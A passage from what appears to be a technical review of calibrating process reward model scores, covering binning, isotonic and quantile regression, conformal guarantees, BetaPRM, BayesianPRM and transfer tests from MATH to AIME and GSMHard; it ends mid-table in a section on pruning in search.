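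Histogram binning divides the scale into bins of equal width and replaces each score with the average pass rate of the calibration cases in its bin. If that rate is 0.55 for scores between 0.8 and 0.9, every new score in that range becomes 0.55. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the error, but it needs enough cases in every bin. With 20 cases in a bin and one verdict per case, the replacement value has a standard error of about 0.1. Binning also discards the order of scores within a bin, and noise can put neighbouring bins in the wrong order.

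Isotonic regression finds the function g that minimizes Σ(g(score) − share)² and never decreases as the score rises. Suppose a developer has six prefixes with eight rollouts each:

| Raw score | Rollouts that passed | Share | Isotonic fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.55 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| 0.90 | 6 | 0.750 | 0.688 |
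| 0.97 | 5 | 0.625 | 0.688 |

The usual algorithm works up the list and averages any neighbours that are out of order. The shares 0.500 and 0.375 become 0.4375 each. The next share, 0.250, is lower than that, so the algorithm averages it in too, and all three become 9/24 = 0.375. The last two shares are also out of order and become 0.688 each.

Refitting reduces the mean squared gap between the score and the share of successful rollouts from 0.097 to 0.007, but this overstates the improvement. If the fitted values were the true probabilities, the noise in eight rollouts would produce a mean squared gap of about 0.026 on average. The refit has fitted some of that noise, so the developer needs to test it on other problems.

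All three methods give the same probability to any two prefixes with the same score, even if one passes 90% of the time and the other 30%.

Park and colleagues compared these simple methods with their own and report that theirs had the lowest error for all three scorers. The simple methods often helped with weak generators such as Llama-3.2-1B, whose success the scorers mostly overestimate. They argue that the simple methods work only when a scorer errs consistently in one direction, but histogram binning and isotonic regression can raise low scores while lowering high ones. Given enough data from similar problems, either should bring the ECE close to zero. Their main limitation is that they can't assign different probabilities to prefixes with equal scores, which affects the Brier score.

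### Quantile regression on the scorer itself

Park and colleagues retrain part of the scorer, so its new output can depend on anything in the prefix. They replace the output layer with one that estimates the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the success probability. For quantile level β, output r and observed share K/N, the training loss (called the pinball loss) is

β × (K/N − r) if the share is above r, and (1 − β) × (r − K/N) if it is below.

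At β = 0.1, an overestimate adds nine times as much to the loss as an underestimate of the same size. Increasing r slightly raises the loss at a rate of 1 − β for every share below r and lowers it at a rate of β for every share above r. The two effects balance when a fraction β of the shares lies below r, which makes r the β-quantile.

The low quantile is used to set sampling budgets. Suppose a scorer can't distinguish between two equally common kinds of problem, one with a pass probability of 0.1 and the other 0.7, and a system wants a 99% chance of at least one pass. Using the mean probability, 0.4, gives a budget of 10 samples. The chance of at least one pass is then almost 100% for the easier problems but only 65% for the harder ones, or 83% overall. Extra samples on the easier problems can't make up the shortfall because their chance is already close to its maximum. Using the 10th percentile,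 0.1, gives a budget of 44 samples, which meets the target for both kinds.

The calibration data came from running the rollout procedure described earlier on 500 problems from the training part of MATH. Each generator needs its own set. The new output weights start as the old "good" weights minus the old "bad" ones, so the retrained scorer begins with its original scores. Training then adjusts small additions to every fourth layer of the network and leaves the original weights unchanged, so a system can compute both sets of scores and use the original ones for ranking and the new ones for budgets.

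The next table shows the Qwen scorer's results on MATH500. Its fourth column gives the variant of ECE that weights all bins equally.

| Generator | ECE before | ECE after | Equal-weight error after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.184 | 0.241 | 0.069 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.188 | 0.205 | 0.121 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.109 | 0.161 | 0.089 |
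| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.146 | 0.154 | 0.127 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.113 | 0.148 | 0.083 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.123 | 0.101 | 0.082 |

Refitting reduced the ECE by 66% for Llama-3.2-1B but by only 9% for Qwen-2.5-1.5B. The remaining ECE is between 0.086 and 0.152, so a refitted score of 0.8 could easily be 0.1 away from the pass rate.

The Brier scores improved more than the changes in ECE would suggest. For R1-Qwen-7B, the Brier score fell by 0.065 and the ECE by only 0.024. Rescaling the old scores alone could lower the Brier score that much only if the raw errors were concentrated in a few very large gaps between score and success rate. Retraining therefore probably also helped the scorer separate promising prefixes from poor ones, which no function of the old score could do.

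The equal-weight error rose from 0.098 to 0.123 for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 0.110 to 0.113 for R1-Qwen-7B. This measure gives a bin with ten prefixes as much weight as one with ten thousand, so it is sensitive to errors at scores that the refitted model rarely gives. However, as mentioned earlier, its raw values may be copies of the raw ECE, so the increases may not be real.

Some of the remaining ECE may arise because Park and colleagues evaluate the median output, while ECE compares scores with mean pass rates. If 60% of a group of indistinguishable prefixes pass with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.1, the median is 0.9 and the mean is 0.58, so a perfectly trained median output would look 0.32 too high. A fourth output trained with squared error would estimate the mean and add almost no computation.

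### The quantile guarantee and its conditions

Park and colleagues prove that if a system sets its number of samples from the low quantile, at least one sample will pass with probability at least C × (1 − m). C is the target probability, and m is the miss rate, the share of cases whose true success probability is below the predicted quantile. With a target of 99% and a miss rate of 10%, the guaranteed probability is at least 89.1%.

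The proof uses conformal prediction, which turns a model's errors on held-out cases into a bound on its errors on new ones. The developer fits the quantile on one part of the calibration data. On the other part, the developer measures how far each prediction exceeds the actual success probability. With 99 held-out cases and a desired miss rate of 10%, the 90th smallest of these differences is the margin to subtract from every new prediction. The result is a lower bound that holds at least 90% of the time, however poor the model. (A poor model just needs a larger margin, which makes the bound less useful.)

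Park and colleagues leave the predicted quantile as it is instead of subtracting a margin. They take the miss rate from held-out data, and it may exceed the nominal 10%. At a miss rate of 25%, the guarantee falls to 74%.

The theorem also has several conditions:

- The new cases must be exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. Harder problems, a different generator or the survivors of a beam search all violate this. So does counting thousands of prefixes from the same 500 problems as separate cases.
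- The held-out success probabilities must be exact, whereas eight rollouts give noisy estimates.
- The number of samples must have no upper limit. The experiments stop at 64, which is too few for a 99% chance if the predicted quantile is below about 0.07.
- To return a correct answer, the system must also recognize a passing solution among its samples. The guarantee covers only the presence of one.

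The guarantee also holds only on average over inputs. The conformal step limits the overall miss rate, although the theorem is written as if it held for each input separately. With a 10% miss rate, the misses could be exactly the hardest tenth of the problems.

### One curve for all quantiles

Separately trained quantiles can contradict each other, for example when the 10th percentile is 0.40 and the median is 0.35. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (May 2026) avoids this with a single curve that gives a success probability for every quantile level. A system can then get the 7th percentile, for example, without retraining.

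The method comes from optimal transport, the study of how to move one distribution onto another while minimizing a measure such as total squared distance. On a line, the plan that minimizes total squared distance keeps the points in order. For example, moving 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.8 to 0.6 gives a total of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while moving 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.1 gives 0.16 + 0.49 = 0.65. If the starting points are quantile levels spread evenly from 0 to 1, this plan sends each level to the matching quantile of the target distribution.

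A neural network learns this plan separately for each hidden state, the internal values from which the scorer computes its score. The network is designed so that its output is the slope of a convex function. Such a slope never decreases, so a higher quantile level can't give a lower probability.

This makes the curve consistent but not necessarily accurate, since a curve can rise smoothly and still be too high everywhere. The theory also has a gap, because the paper describes the starting distribution as the scorer's raw scores, but a given hidden state produces only one score, so there is no spread of scores to move.

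The paper compares the method with a version of quantile regression on the 500 training problems that Park and colleagues used for calibration. The table gives the ECE of the Qwen scorer.

| Generator | Raw | Optimal transport | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.440 | 0.077 | 0.384 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.388 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.211 | 0.052 | 0.108 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.283 | 0.131 | 0.048 |
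| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.188 | 0.031 | 0.092 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.171 | 0.028 | 0.087 |

Optimal transport reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) by 69.5% on average, and quantile regression reduced it by 47.1%. Neither figure comes from an independent test, because four-fifths of the problems were training data and the method used the remaining fifth to decide when to stop training.

The comparison with quantile regression is also uneven. The baseline trains a single linear layer on stored hidden states, with 11 quantiles. In their appendix, Park and colleagues describe using three quantiles and making changes deeper in the network, although their introduction mentions training only the output layer. The paper also evaluates optimal transport by the mean of its curve but quantile regression by its median, which puts quantile regression at a disadvantage on ECE.

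The baseline's Brier score of 0.231 for Llama-3.2-1B is suspiciously poor. If the average pass rate is near the 23% that Park and colleagues measured on MATH500, predicting that rate for every prefix would give a score of 0.18 or lower. The baseline was tested mostly on its own training data, so if it still did worse than a constant prediction, it probably wasn't trained properly.

The results were weaker for the other scorers. With ReasonEval, optimal transport cut the ECE by 25.7% on average but doubled it for Qwen-2.5-7B, from 0.098 to 0.199. With Math-Shepherd, which had the lowest raw errors, the average reduction was 9.0%, and quantile regression raised the error by 1.2%.

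### Training on pass counts

The methods so far correct a finished scorer. Li and colleagues instead change how the scorer learns in the first place. Their model, BetaPRM, outputs a mean μ and a concentration κ for each prefix. Together these define a Beta distribution over the success probability, with standard deviation √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)). The probability of K passes in N rollouts is then

Pr(K) = C(N, K) × B(K + α, N − K + β) / B(α, β), with α = μκ and β = (1 − μ)κ,

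where C(N, K) counts the ways to choose K rollouts from N and B is the Beta function. This is the Beta-Binomial distribution, and the training loss is −log Pr(K).

Suppose the mean is 0.5 and there are 16 rollouts. At κ = 2, all success probabilities are equally likely under the scorer's distribution, so every count from 0 to 16 has a probability of 1/17 and a loss of 2.8. At κ = 100, the standard deviation is 0.05. Eight passes then have a probability of 0.18 and a loss of 1.7, but zero passes have a probability of about 1 in 23,000 and a loss of 10. A high concentration therefore helps only where the mean is reliably close to the truth.

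Li and colleagues add a regularizer, 0.05 × |μ − K/N| × κ, which penalizes high concentration κ when the mean μ differs from the observed share K/N. They block its effect on μ, so it changes only κ. However, even when a mean of 0.5 is exactly correct, noise in 16 rollouts makes the share differ from it by about 0.10 on average. The penalty therefore makes the model less confident than the counts alone would justify.

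BetaPRM and a standard scorer were trained on 3.2 million solution steps from problems that include images, with 16 rollouts per step. The standard scorer was trained with cross-entropy to predict the share of rollouts that succeeded. Each scorer was then used to choose among 16 solutions per problem on four benchmarks. BetaPRM's average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher, depending on which of four base models (7 to 14 billion parameters) it used. Removing the regularizer, which was tested with one of these base models, lowered accuracy by 1.0 point.

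The standard scorer's selection rule averages the step scores, while BetaPRM's also subtracts a penalty for the share of steps whose uncertainty exceeds a cutoff. Li and colleagues chose the penalty and cutoff from 15 combinations, so some of the gain could come from this tuning. On OlympiadBench, each problem is worth two-thirds of a point, so the largest gain there, 4.00 points, amounts to only six problems.

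Li and colleagues don't report an ECE or a Brier score, so they test the usefulness of the scores rather than their calibration. They say the regularizer improves the calibration of the concentration, but their evidence is selection accuracy.

Qiao and colleagues later measured the calibration directly, using their own training runs. BetaPRM had a higher ECE than a standard scorer on all four of their benchmarks, by 0.006 to 0.056. On three of the four, the difference was larger than either model's standard deviation across three training runs. This may be because the Beta-Binomial loss fits the whole distribution of counts, so its fitted mean can differ from the average success probability if the real spread isn't Beta-shaped. Cross-entropy targets that average whatever the spread.

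### An ensemble weighted towards lower scores

Qiao and colleagues published their own method, BayesianPRM, in October 2026. It addresses both parts of the error they distinguish, the scorer's own and the one that comes from a change of generator. The model has 20 output heads on a shared 8-billion-parameter network, each of which gives its own score r. A fixed random function added to each head keeps the heads from becoming identical. The final score is a weighted average, with

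weight of a head ∝ Pr(K | N, r)^(1/0.05) × e^(−r/0.05).

The first factor favours heads that predict the rollout counts well. New prefixes have no counts, so a small network trained on a held-out fifth of the data predicts this factor for them. The second factor favours heads with low scores to counter overestimation.

Despite its name, the method is far from Bayes' rule at these settings. Bayes' rule would use the likelihood unchanged, but the first factor raises it to the 20th power, as if the 16 rollouts were 320 with the same pass rate. The second factor is a deliberate bias that doesn't come from data.

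Suppose three equally reliable heads score a prefix at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. Their plain average is 0.63. The second factor weights them in proportion to 1, 0.14 and 0.002, which gives a final score of 0.51, close to the lowest of the three. If all three heads gave 0.8, the final score would stay at 0.8. The correction therefore depends on how much the heads disagree, and they may agree on a prefix that a weaker generator can't finish.

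The test used 1,000 prefixes from each benchmark and 16 rollouts per prefix. The table gives averages over the four benchmarks.

| Scorer | ECE | Brier score | Part from overestimates | Best-of-16 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.257 | 0.209 | 0.195 | 55.0% |
| BetaPRM | 0.286 | 0.225 | 0.215 | 55.7% |
| BayesianPRM | 0.186 | 0.173 | 0.148 | 56.5% |

BayesianPRM has the lowest calibration error, but at 0.186 it is still large. Underestimates contribute more to its Brier score than to the standard scorer's (0.026 against 0.015), as expected from a method that favours low scores. Removing either factor lowered best-of-16 accuracy by 0.5 to 1.1 points, which is about as much as it varies between runs.

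BayesianPRM's main practical advantage is that it needs no rollouts from the generator it will score. Quantile regression and optimal transport need roughly 640,000 rollouts for each new generator at the scale of Park and colleagues' experiments.

### Scorers that rank badly

A correction based on the score alone can't improve a poor ranking. Suppose prefixes scored 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 pass 75%, 50% and 25% of the time. Isotonic regression can't reverse the order, so it averages all three and returns 0.5 for every prefix. The ECE is then zero, but the scores no longer distinguish one prefix from another.

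Methods that use the hidden state can change the order, but only if that state contains the information needed to do so. *Distributional Process Reward Models* lists this among its limitations, saying that calibration depends on how well the original scorer ranks. The final Brier scores fit this claim better than the percentage reductions, which depend heavily on the starting point. ReasonEval had a larger percentage reduction than Math-Shepherd even though it ranks worse. The next table shows the final Brier scores alongside the accuracy that Park and colleagues measured when each scorer chose among 64 solutions to each MATH500 problem, averaged over the six generators.

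| Scorer | Best-of-64 accuracy | Raw Brier score | Brier score after optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.8% | 0.239 | 0.126 |
| Math-Shepherd | 69.6% | 0.166 | 0.151 |
| ReasonEval | 56.8% | 0.235 | 0.171 |

Before refitting, Math-Shepherd had by far the best Brier score and the Qwen scorer had the worst. After refitting, the scorers' order by Brier score matched their order by how well they select solutions. Park and colleagues also found that the Qwen scorer was the best calibrated after they applied their own method. Three scorers are a small sample, but the results suggest that a developer choosing a scorer to refit should give more weight to how well it ranks solutions than to its raw calibration.

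The attempts ReasonEval selects are correct less often than a single random attempt, which is correct 60.3% of the time on average. A correction that preserves the order of its scores would not change any of these selections.

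## Transfer tests on harder problems and unfamiliar generators

Developers who refit a scorer usually want to use it on new problems, and sometimes with new generators. Two research groups took corrections learned on MATH problems and tested them on the harder AIME contest problems. Both found that the correction lowered the Qwen scorer's expected calibration error (ECE) for all six generators, but the remaining error was below 0.10 in one group's tests and as high as 0.55 in the other's. With a different scorer, the transferred correction more than doubled the error for some generators.

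### What can change

A transfer can involve three kinds of change:

- Harder problems lower the pass rate, and they may also make wrong solutions more difficult to recognize.
- A different generator changes the success probability of the same prefix.
- A different domain or writing style changes the text that the scorer reads, so even its ranking may fail.

Many transfer tests change both the problem difficulty and the generator. For example, going from a Llama model's short solutions on MATH to an R1-distilled model's long ones on AIME changes the difficulty, the generator and the solution style. A single expected calibration error (ECE) can't separate the effects of these changes.

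### Correcting for a new pass rate

The simplest case is a change in the pass rate alone. Let π be the pass rate on the old problems. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a solution with score s passes are

odds(pass | s) = π/(1 − π) × Pr(s | pass)/Pr(s | fail).

Suppose the pass rate changes to π′, but passing solutions receive the same spread of scores as before, and so do failing ones. The last ratio then stays the same, which gives

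new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

For example, a calibrated score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. If the pass rate falls from 50% to 10%, the overall odds of passing fall ninefold, from 1 to 1/9. The odds for a solution scored 0.8 fall to 4/9, so its corrected probability is 4/13, or about 0.31. A solution would need an original score of about 0.973 to have an 80% chance of passing on the new problems.

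The assumption holds exactly when a developer has chosen the training examples by outcome. One of the software-agent reward models described earlier was trained on eight failures for every success and then used to score an agent that solves 67% of its issues. Multiplying the odds by about 16 would correct for that difference, raising a score of 0.11 to 0.67.

Correcting a value estimate for a lower pass rate assumes that correct and wrong solutions each look clean as often as before, which is usually false on harder problems. Suppose that 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones look clean. At a pass rate of 50%, a clean-looking solution passes 75% of the time, and correcting for a pass rate of 10% lowers this to 25%. But if the harder problems produce subtler mistakes, so that 60% of wrong solutions look clean, only about 14% of clean-looking solutions pass.

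The correction can also be too strong. A scorer that outputs exact success probabilities needs no correction, because it already gives lower scores to harder problems. Fewer prefixes would score 0.8 on the new set, but 80% of those would still pass, so changing their score to 0.31 would be a serious error. Real scorers account for some of the added difficulty, so the right adjustment often lies between none and the full correction.

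The correction also requires an estimate of the new pass rate. If 6 of 60 attempts pass, the estimate is 10%, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Lowering or raising that estimate by one standard error changes the corrected value from 0.31 to 0.20 or 0.39.

### A test on grade-school problems

*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) provides data for a rough test of this correction. Five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered questions from GSM8K, the collection by Cobbe and colleagues, and from GSMHard, which replaces the numbers in GSM8K questions with larger ones. Each model then judged its own answer, and its probability for "True" served as the score. Ma and colleagues fitted Platt scaling, which has a slope and a constant on the log-odds scale, to each set separately.

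If the sets differed only in pass rate, the slope would stay the same and the constant would change by the difference in the log-odds of passing. The table compares this prediction with the fitted constants.

| Model | Pass rate, GSM8K | Pass rate, GSMHard | Predicted change | Fitted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.4% | 35.0% | −2.16 | −2.22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.5% | 25.8% | −2.29 | −2.43 |
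| Qwen3-4B | 93.8% | 70.1% | −1.86 | −1.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 65.0% | 32.0% | −1.37 | −1.75 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 95.8% | 81.0% | −1.68 | −2.92 |

The prediction is close for three models and poor for Qwen3-8B-Thinking. That model's slope also rose, from 0.39 to 0.52, which partly offsets its lower constant at high scores. The pass rates come from test questions and the constants from separate fitting questions, so small differences mean little. The correction failed for one model in five even under favourable conditions, since the two sets differ mainly in their numbers.

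### Corrections moved between datasets and models

Ma and colleagues also applied corrections fitted on one model and dataset to another without changing them. The score here was the average probability the model gave to the tokens of its final answer. In the next table, "Llama" is Llama-3.1-8B and "Qwen" is Qwen3-4B. The values are ECEs on the target, and the last column shows the ECE after fitting isotonic regression on the target itself.

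| Fitted on | Applied to | Raw | Transferred isotonic | Transferred temperature | Isotonic fitted on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.539 | 0.064 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.056 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.244 | 0.077 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.304 | 0.051 | 0.019 |
| Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.019 |
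| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.624 | 0.824 | 0.056 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.113 | 0.295 | 0.077 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.095 | 0.304 | 0.064 |

Corrections fitted on GSM8K, the easier set, helped on GSMHard, but those fitted on GSMHard mostly made the scores worse on GSM8K. The difference in pass rates explains much of this. Llama's raw scores average about 0.97 on GSMHard, where 35% of its answers are right. The isotonic correction from GSM8K lowers that average to about 0.76, which is still far too high. The correction from GSMHard lowers the average on GSM8K to about 0.47, though 82% of the answers there are right.

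The worst result came from applying Qwen's GSM8K temperature to Llama. The resulting ECE of 0.824 equals Llama's accuracy on that set, so nearly every answer must have received a probability near zero. Qwen's raw probabilities are extremely close to 1, and lowering them required a temperature of 3.9, about twice Llama's. The same temperature reduced Llama's less extreme probabilities almost to zero.

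Only one of the 16 transferred corrections, the isotonic one from Qwen to Llama on GSMHard, reduced a raw error above 0.10 to below 0.10. These scores are token probabilities, not outputs of a trained value model, so the sizes of the errors may differ for value models. But any correction that depends only on the score could have the same problem, because it doesn't adjust when the pass rate or the usual range of scores changes.

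### Corrections learned on MATH and tested on AIME

A retrained scorer can use the problem's text, so it may detect that a contest question is harder. Park et al. and *Distributional Process Reward Models* both tested this on AIME 2024 and 2025 after refitting on MATH problems. The table gives their ECEs for the Qwen scorer and the generators' single-attempt pass rates.

| Generator | Pass rate | Raw, Park and colleagues | Refitted, same paper | Raw, *Distributional Process Reward Models* | Optimal transport, same paper | Quantile regression, same paper |
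|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 0.236 | 0.004 | 0.575 | 0.088 | 0.514 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 0.284 | 0.078 | 0.617 | 0.401 | 0.551 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 9.3% | 0.401 | 0.087 | 0.684 | 0.340 | 0.517 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.9% | 0.355 | 0.098 | 0.564 | 0.301 | 0.473 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 7.8% | 0.476 | 0.076 | 0.765 | 0.396 | 0.416 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 14.1% | 0.508 | 0.069 | 0.770 | 0.423 | 0.433 |

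The raw error was largest for the weakest generator on MATH500, but on AIME it was largest for R1-Qwen-7B, which had the highest pass rate. Adding the pass rate to the ECE, as before, gives a mean raw score of about 0.24 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.65 for R1-Qwen-7B in Park and colleagues' results. The scorer rated the stronger model's attempts much higher, but most of them also failed.

Low pass rates make the small refitted errors in the fourth column easy to achieve. A scorer that gave every prefix a zero would have an ECE equal to the mean pass rate, which should be close to the figures in the second column. For Llama-3.2-1B, that ECE is 0.004, the same as the refitted scorer's. The refitted scorer has a clearly lower ECE than the constant zero only for R1-Qwen-7B (0.069 against 0.141), and a clearly higher one for Llama-3.1-8B (0.078 against 0.027).

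The Brier score leads to the same conclusion for Llama-3.1-8B. The refitted scorer had a Brier score of 0.041, which is worse than always predicting zero. A constant prediction of zero has a Brier score equal to the mean of the squared pass rates. This is at most the mean pass rate, about 0.027, because a number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square.

This comparison slightly understates the refitted scorer's achievement, since someone has to know that AIME is very hard before choosing to predict zero. Park and colleagues trained the scorer only on MATH problems, so it must have picked up the difficulty from the text. But this doesn't show that it can identify the few AIME prefixes that will succeed.

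Refitting often seems to leave large errors when ECE weights all bins equally. On AIME, this variant of ECE was still between 0.126 and 0.399 after refitting, and was highest for Llama-3.1-8B. High-scoring prefixes are rare on AIME, so their errors show up mainly in this measure. A user who acts only on high scores would therefore face much larger errors than those in the fourth column.

Park and colleagues also report that temperature scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression performed poorly on AIME. This is expected, because a binning rule fitted on MATH that maps raw scores near 0.9 to 0.55 does the same on AIME, even if only 5% pass there. Neither paper includes the odds correction for the new pass rate, which would have been an easy baseline to add.

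The contests also provide little data. AIME has two exams a year with 15 questions each, so the two years contain 60 problems. *Distributional Process Reward Models* counts 90, listing 60 for 2025. A pass rate of 0.4% on 60 problems could come from a single problem that Llama-3.2-1B solves a quarter of the time.

### Why the two AIME results differ

Part of the disagreement existed before any refitting. The raw errors in the later paper are 1.5 to 2.4 times as high as those in the earlier paper, although it uses the earlier paper's released data. As discussed in the comparison on MATH500, the two papers probably combined step scores differently or averaged over different prefixes.

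How each paper refitted the scorer probably matters more for the final errors. Park and colleagues changed weights inside the network, so the scorer could learn new signs of difficulty. Both methods in *Distributional Process Reward Models* work on stored hidden states and can use only the signs already in those states. With quantile regression on the same scorer and generator, Park and colleagues report a final error of 0.004 and the later paper reports 0.514, so the two implementations differ greatly. The later paper's version may also have been poorly trained, as its results on MATH suggested.

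The choice between median and mean could also contribute. Park and colleagues reported the median, which tends to be lower on a set where nearly everything fails, while the optimal-transport results use the mean. But the later paper's quantile regression also uses the median and has the highest errors after refitting, so this choice can't be the main reason.

An experiment applying both refits to the same prefixes and raw scores would settle much of this. Until someone runs it, it is safer to expect errors closer to 0.4 than 0.1 on a much harder problem set.

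### When a correction goes the wrong way

The results for Math-Shepherd show how a correction can backfire. On average over the six generators, optimal transport raised its ECE on AIME by 48% and quantile regression raised it by 56%. The damage from optimal transport was worst for the R1-distilled generators:

| Generator | Raw ECE on AIME | After optimal transport |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.220 | 0.544 |
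| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.220 | 0.550 |

Math-Shepherd mostly underestimated these generators' success on MATH problems. A correction fitted on MATH would therefore raise its scores, perhaps because long, self-correcting solutions usually reach the right answer on problems of that difficulty. Such solutions are usually wrong on AIME, where the raw scores were already too high. Nearly all of the error after refitting comes from overestimates, which fits this explanation.

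ReasonEval was less affected. Optimal transport lowered its ECE by about a third on average but raised it from 0.589 to 0.668 for Qwen-2.5-7B. *Distributional Process Reward Models* lists sensitivity to such changes in the problems as a limitation of the method.

### Solutions from reasoning models

Reasoning models write long solutions in which they check their work and change direction. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the Qwen scorer could guide them. The experiments used three reasoning models (Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode, R1-Llama-8B and gpt-oss-20b) and four ordinary 7-billion-parameter mathematics models. At each step, the generator wrote five possible continuations, each ending at a blank line, and the system kept the highest-scoring one. The problems came from MATH500, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench.

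Guidance raised the accuracy of some ordinary models by more than 70% in relative terms, but it did not help the reasoning models and lowered their accuracy by up to 14%. DeepSeekMath, an ordinary model also trained with reinforcement learning, did not get worse, so Dontsov and colleagues suspect that the thinking style causes the problem rather than reinforcement learning itself.

To find the cause, they trained a simple linear model to predict the scorer's final score from its activations at each layer. For ordinary solutions, the linear model could predict almost nothing from the early layers, and its accuracy peaked in the second half of the network. For reasoning models' solutions, it already explained more than 60% of the variation in the score at the second of 28 layers. Early layers mostly carry information about individual tokens and their neighbours, so this suggests the scorer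 relied on superficial features of the text.

A second analysis used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations down into many features, only a few of them active at once. Of 50 features that responded mainly to reasoning models' text, 40 responded to formatting, such as whitespace, punctuation and unusual characters, and 10 responded to mathematical content.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the selection favoured features that distinguish one kind of text from another, and the two kinds obviously differ in formatting. A feature can also be active without affecting the score. Removing the 40 features and measuring how the scores change would test their effect more directly.

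Park and colleagues found that, on MATH500, the same scorer raised the accuracy of R1-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, from 67% to 82% by choosing among 64 finished solutions. Using the scorer in a beam search over partial solutions raised accuracy to only 70%. Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary model, did better with beam search (66%) than with choosing among finished solutions (64%). So the scorer can rank a reasoning model's finished solutions reasonably well, but it seems to compare the model's steps poorly. A step is the text between two blank lines and may contain only a remark such as "let me check that", which gives the scorer little besides style to judge.

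Dontsov and colleagues measured accuracy under guidance, not calibration. Their result still matters for transferred probabilities because a simple refit preserves a scorer's ranking, and that ranking isn't useful if the scorer can't pick the best of five steps.

### From mathematics to code

*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) notes that most datasets for training process reward models cover only mathematics. Findings from mathematics may not hold elsewhere. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared four types of scorer in 14 domains. Ordinary outcome and process reward models performed about equally well. Outcome models that generate a written assessment consistently outperformed the other three types, while process models that generate one were not competitive. The paper also argues that process models are more likely to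 err on longer solutions.

In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues study the move from mathematics to programming in systems that use extra computation to improve their answers. Better selection of programs would show that the ranking transfers, but a score of 0.8 could still correspond to a different success rate in code than in mathematics. Neither of the papers with AIME results measured calibration on code. Park and colleagues name code generation as future work, and *Distributional Process Reward Models* leaves other domains as an open question.

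The odds correction may not be enough for code, because it assumes that the spread of scores among failures is constant. Scorers that don't run the program tend to miss edge cases, so they would give many failing programs high scores and change that spread.

### Checks before using a transferred probability

A user can find most of these problems with a small set of graded attempts from the new setting. To check scores on prefixes, the user can cut each attempt at a random point and have the generator that the system will use finish it once.

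1. Grade one attempt at each of 100 new problems and compare the mean score with the pass rate. The pass rate has a standard error of at most 0.05, so a gap of more than 0.10 is probably real.
2. Compare the Brier score with that of a constant prediction equal to the pass rate. If the scorer doesn't beat the constant, its values are no better than the average.
3. Check the ranking on several attempts at the same problem, since a correction based on the score alone can't repair it.
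4. Grade extra cases with high scores if the system will act on them. To support a claim that at least 80% pass, with 95% confidence, 14 independent cases in a row must pass, since 0.8¹⁴ is about 0.04.
5. Change the spacing and layout of some finished solutions without changing their content, then score them again. The checker's verdict should stay the same, so a large change in the score points to a dependence on style.
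6. Fit a new correction on half of the problems and test it on the other half, next to the odds correction and the raw scores. Ma and colleagues found that 50 graded examples were often enough for a substantial improvement. Easy sets needed more, because a small sample from them contains few confident mistakes.
7. Repeat the checks after any change to the generator, its prompt, its temperature or its length limit.

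## Search experiments on pruning and early abandonment

Discarding a partial solution because of a wrong score can lose every answer that would have followed from it, while a wrong score on a finished solution loses at most one. Nobody learns how a discarded path would have ended. In beam search experiments on mathematics, the losses from pruning grew with the size of the search, until plain repeated sampling solved more problems. Abandoning a single attempt to start a new one has also performed poorly. In the largest test, on coding agents, finishing the attempt was better in 216 of 224 comparisons.

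### How pruning errors add up

A path is viable if the generator can still reach a passing solution from it. If only one viable path is left and each round of pruning has a 5% chance of discarding it, the path survives ten rounds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, and 30 rounds with probability 21%. For the path to survive 90% of the time, the chance of discarding it can be at most about 1% per round over ten rounds, or 0.35% over 30.

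This calculation treats the rounds as independent. But most of a path's text stays the same from one round to the next, so a path that scores well in one round will probably score well in the next, and the losses may be concentrated in the early rounds. Having several viable paths also helps, unless they are near copies that receive the same wrong score.

Errors shared by all candidates have a different effect from errors that vary between them. The table shows three prefixes of one problem.

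| Prefix | Success probability | Scores if all are 0.2 too high | Scores if only C's is 0.45 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
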